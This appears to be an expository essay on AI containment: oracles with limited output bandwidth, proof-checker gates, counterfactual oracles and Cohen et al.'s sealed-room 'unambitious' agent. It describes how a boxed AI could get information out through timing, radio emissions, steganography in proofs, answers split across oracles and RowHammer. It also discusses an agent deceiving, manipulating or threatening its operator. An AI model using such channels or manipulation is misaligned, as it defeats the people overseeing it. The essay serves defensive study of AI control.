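An analyst over-approximates an opponent by modelling it with every power it has and usually some that it lacks. Any guarantee that holds against the modelled opponent also holds against the real one, because the model covers all the real opponent's strategies. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reason this way about an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release, so they don't have to estimate how persuasive an AI could become.

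However, the guarantee may be too weak to use, as the table shows for the inspection game with ten periods and five inspections.

| What the model lets the AI see | Controller's guaranteed average payoff |
|---|---|
| No inspections | 0 |
| Each inspection as it happens | −0.20 |
| The whole schedule in advance | −1 |

If the AI sees nothing, the controller can inspect five periods at random and have a 50% chance of detecting any violation. If the AI knows the schedule, it waits for a period without an inspection. All three guarantees hold for an AI that actually sees nothing, but the last is useless because the controller could get −1 without inspecting at all.

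A more careful assumption can preserve much of the guarantee. Suppose the controller can show that the schedule leaks in at most one game out of ten, whatever the schedule is. The controller loses 1 in each game with a leak and averages at least −0.20 in the others, so it averages at least −0.28 overall.

Over-approximation only works if the model includes all the AI's powers. An analyst who lets the AI see the schedule but forgets that it might disable an inspection has still left out a move. An analyst can cover moves that nobody has listed by drawing a boundary and assuming the worst about everything inside it. The model can let the AI do anything within its own computer and limit only what comes out. The analyst then has to understand the boundary, which may be much simpler than the AI.

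### Counting the bits

The amount of information that can cross the boundary can be measured in bits. An answer of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so a ten-bit answer has 1,024. Before the AI answers, a person could examine all of them in about 85 hours, at five minutes each. A forty-bit answer has about a trillion possible values, and examining them all at one per second would take roughly 35,000 years.

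Armstrong and O'Rourke call an AI that must choose from a list of vetted answers a low-bandwidth oracle. In one of their examples, the AI chooses from the companies on a stock exchange the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Even then, investors who hear the answer may buy the shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone announces it.

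The number of bits limits how much the AI can communicate, but not how much harm an answer can do. A single bit is dangerous if the question is whether to give another AI control of a power station. To vet a list of answers, the controller has to consider what people will do after hearing each one. If the controller is choosing between two acceptable plans, a dishonest answer can make the outcome worse by at most the difference in value between them. If one plan would be a disaster, the controller shouldn't let an untrusted AI make the choice.

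Short answers can also add up to a long message. A hundred ten-bit answers carry a thousand bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text, and have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations. The controller can examine every answer separately and still miss a message spread across all of them. In a smaller example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the controller trusts only messages of up to five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so it asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If it can't check the first half until it has both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

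One solution is to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. Each oracle must also care only about its own next reward. A worst-case adversary might not care about the reward, so against such an AI the controller has to treat all the answers it will ever receive as one long message and limit its length.

Timing can carry information too. If an answer may arrive in any of 1,000 different seconds, the AI can send almost ten more bits by choosing when to reply. Releasing every answer at a fixed time closes this channel. Silence is also a possible answer, which raises the total from 1,024 to 1,025.

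Physical effects are harder to count. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI could signal to outside observers by adjusting its computation to change the radio waves its computer gives off. Shielding against this exists, but in 2016 it was mainly a military technology. The form of the output also matters, because an AI that produces images could hide messages in them or attack the software that displays them.

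### Letting out only the verdict on a proof

A controller can benefit from a very long output without letting anybody read it. People first write a theorem in a formal language. The AI then writes a proof, and a proof checker inside the container sends out a 1 if the proof is valid and a 0 if it isn't or if time runs out. The controller then destroys the proof.

An AI that answers yes-or-no questions directly can lie either way. If it must instead submit proofs to a sound checker, which outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, it can never get a 1 for a false statement, but it can get a 0 for a true one by withholding the proof. A 0 is therefore weak evidence that the statement is false. Given 100 provable statements, the AI could send up to 100 bits by choosing which ones to prove, and this selection could mislead people even though every 1 was correct.

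Tegmark and Omohundro stress that checking a proof doesn't depend on whether the AI that wrote it is aligned. Checking is also fast. The 300-line checker they describe takes time proportional to the length of the proof, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length.

The checker may be unsound, as Lean's kernel turned out to be in 2026. But if the only wire out of the container carries one bit per theorem at a fixed time, an AI that took over the checker could do no more than send a false 1. Letting people read the proof would remove this limit. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and with one free two-way choice per line it could carry 1.6 megabytes of hidden text or code.

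People can also give the AI the wrong theorem to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture on translating mathematics into a form that computers can check, argues that the main danger is in the translation. If people settle the statement before the AI starts, the AI can't distort it, but people can still make honest mistakes in it.

### Designing the boundary so that it can be checked

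Omohundro argues that the halting problem doesn't make verification impossible for the controller, because the controller can design its own systems to be verifiable. It doesn't need to verify software in general.

Suppose a gate receives ten-bit answers from an AI and passes on only those on an approved list. If the gate has no memory, a table with 1,024 rows describes everything it can do, and a computer can check every row. If it has ten bits of memory, there are about a million combinations of memory and input, which a computer can still check easily. With forty bits of memory there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the analyst would probably need a proof that covers them all at once. In each case, the analyst checks only the gate and doesn't need to understand the AI.

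The check applies only to the gate's design, so the hardware also has to behave as the design assumes. Babcock and colleagues cite an attack called RowHammer, in which a program corrupts a computer's memory by triggering a hardware glitch. Researchers have done this from JavaScript, a language meant to prevent programs from interfering with memory directly. Running the gate on a separate chip would protect it from this attack but would require more equipment.

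### A sealed room and a short-sighted agent

Changing what the AI gains by escaping also simplifies the game. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" normally shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from people, waits for the actual outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to write one that manipulates readers.

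The drawback is that such an oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. In an experiment with 26 fictional companies, publishing a prediction made a company's profit equal to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Publishing a correct prediction of 6 therefore raised the profit from 6 to 7.8.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a theorem about a learning agent with a similar incentive. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. It chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. The operator can't do anything outside the room until the episode has ended,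 so the agent has no use for power in the outside world.

The agent still has to learn what determines its reward. It might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does. An agent that believed it might try to trick the operator into arranging the change.

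Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use to try to exclude theories in which events outside the room affect the reward. Before learning anything, the agent gives each theory a weight that shrinks with the memory needed to predict events during an episode. If each extra unit of memory halves the weight, a theory that needs 20 extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so theories that do this should get less weight than theories that track only the room.

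Their safety theorem is about what happens eventually. With a severe enough memory penalty, the probability is as close to 1 as anyone likes that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a theory in which influencing the outside world earns it nothing. A companion theorem shows that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. The safety theorem depends on four main assumptions:

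- The true account of the world is among the theories the agent considers.
- Among sufficiently accurate theories, those that give the agent a reason to influence the outside world need more memory than the true one.
- No information leaves the room during an episode.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Under the first assumption, the agent is impossible to build because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call the agent "not remotely tractable" but hope that its safety features will transfer to practical systems.

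The evidence for the second assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues compared successful programs in ten simulated control tasks and found that those for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. The network was 20 units wide in the simplest task, which had two dimensions, and 1,600 in the hardest, which had 24. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and it doesn't test whether an accurate theory of the room plus the outside world always needs more memory than an accurate theory of the room alone.

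To meet the third assumption, they sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a cage to block radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. They consider the risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and note that a human body stops only about one every few years.

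When Cohen posted an early version on the Alignment Forum, some commenters objected that the safety guarantee begins only after an unknown number of episodes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought such a guarantee was easier to get than it sounds, because it implicitly assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. Another commenter wanted a guarantee for every episode, or at least a limit on the total loss. Cohen later changed how the agent weights its theories and added "asymptotically" to the title, but the guarantee still applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it can form elaborate plans for the outside world, but they haven't proved this.

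Christiano also objected that the agent would give answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that it would manipulate the operator's mind if that brought more reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has a reason to deceive the operator, but argue that this isn't dangerous in an agent with no outside ambitions, because people can discover the error and try again. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. They reply that it could do so only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

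These replies, like the theorem, concern an agent that wants exactly the reward its designers chose. An AI that wanted something else might not care when the episode ended, and it could use its text to recruit the operator for a later plan. The sealed room alone therefore does not bound what a worst-case adversary could do.

### What the restrictions cost

Each of these restrictions makes the AI less useful. One page of ordinary text contains about 24,000 bits, so a ten-bit channel rules out nearly everything people now ask of AI, including writing software and using the internet. Babcock and colleagues judged that the containment measures proposed before 2016 were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt.

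A developer may refuse a restriction even when it would make society as a whole better off. Suppose an unrestricted AI earns its developer 100 but has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs 2,000, and the developer bears a tenth of that cost. A restricted AI earns 10 and is safe. Society can expect 0 from the unrestricted AI and 10 from the restricted one, but the developer can expect 90 from the unrestricted one. A competitor that takes the risk also puts pressure on developers who would rather not take it.

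Some valuable tasks, however, need only a narrow channel, and the best examples come from the machine-checked mathematics of 2026. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries run to 180 million lines, but a user mainly needs to know which of the 239 entry points passed. That takes 239 bits, and a sound checker would prevent false passes. People already had the programs and knew which properties they wanted, so they needed only the verdicts from the AI. Anthropic did not limit the AI to such a narrow channel.

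Reporting a bug takes more bits, but twenty are enough to identify any line in a program of a million lines, and a programmer can then examine that line without the AI's help. The controller doesn't have to vet each of the million possible answers, because a false report wastes the programmer's time whichever line it names. The AI could still conceal the most serious bug by pointing to lesser ones.

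A single bit can also be valuable in pure mathematics. One bit was enough to report that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, which removed the support for a lower bound on the computation needed to plan with informative sensors. But anyone who wanted to use OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT had to read it, which required a channel that could carry many more bits.

Verdicts on proofs are useful only when people already know which theorem they want to settle. In much research, including AI safety research, finding the right statement to prove is most of the work. An AI that suggested statements would help far more, but people would have to read its suggestions, and an adversarial AI could choose them to steer the research.
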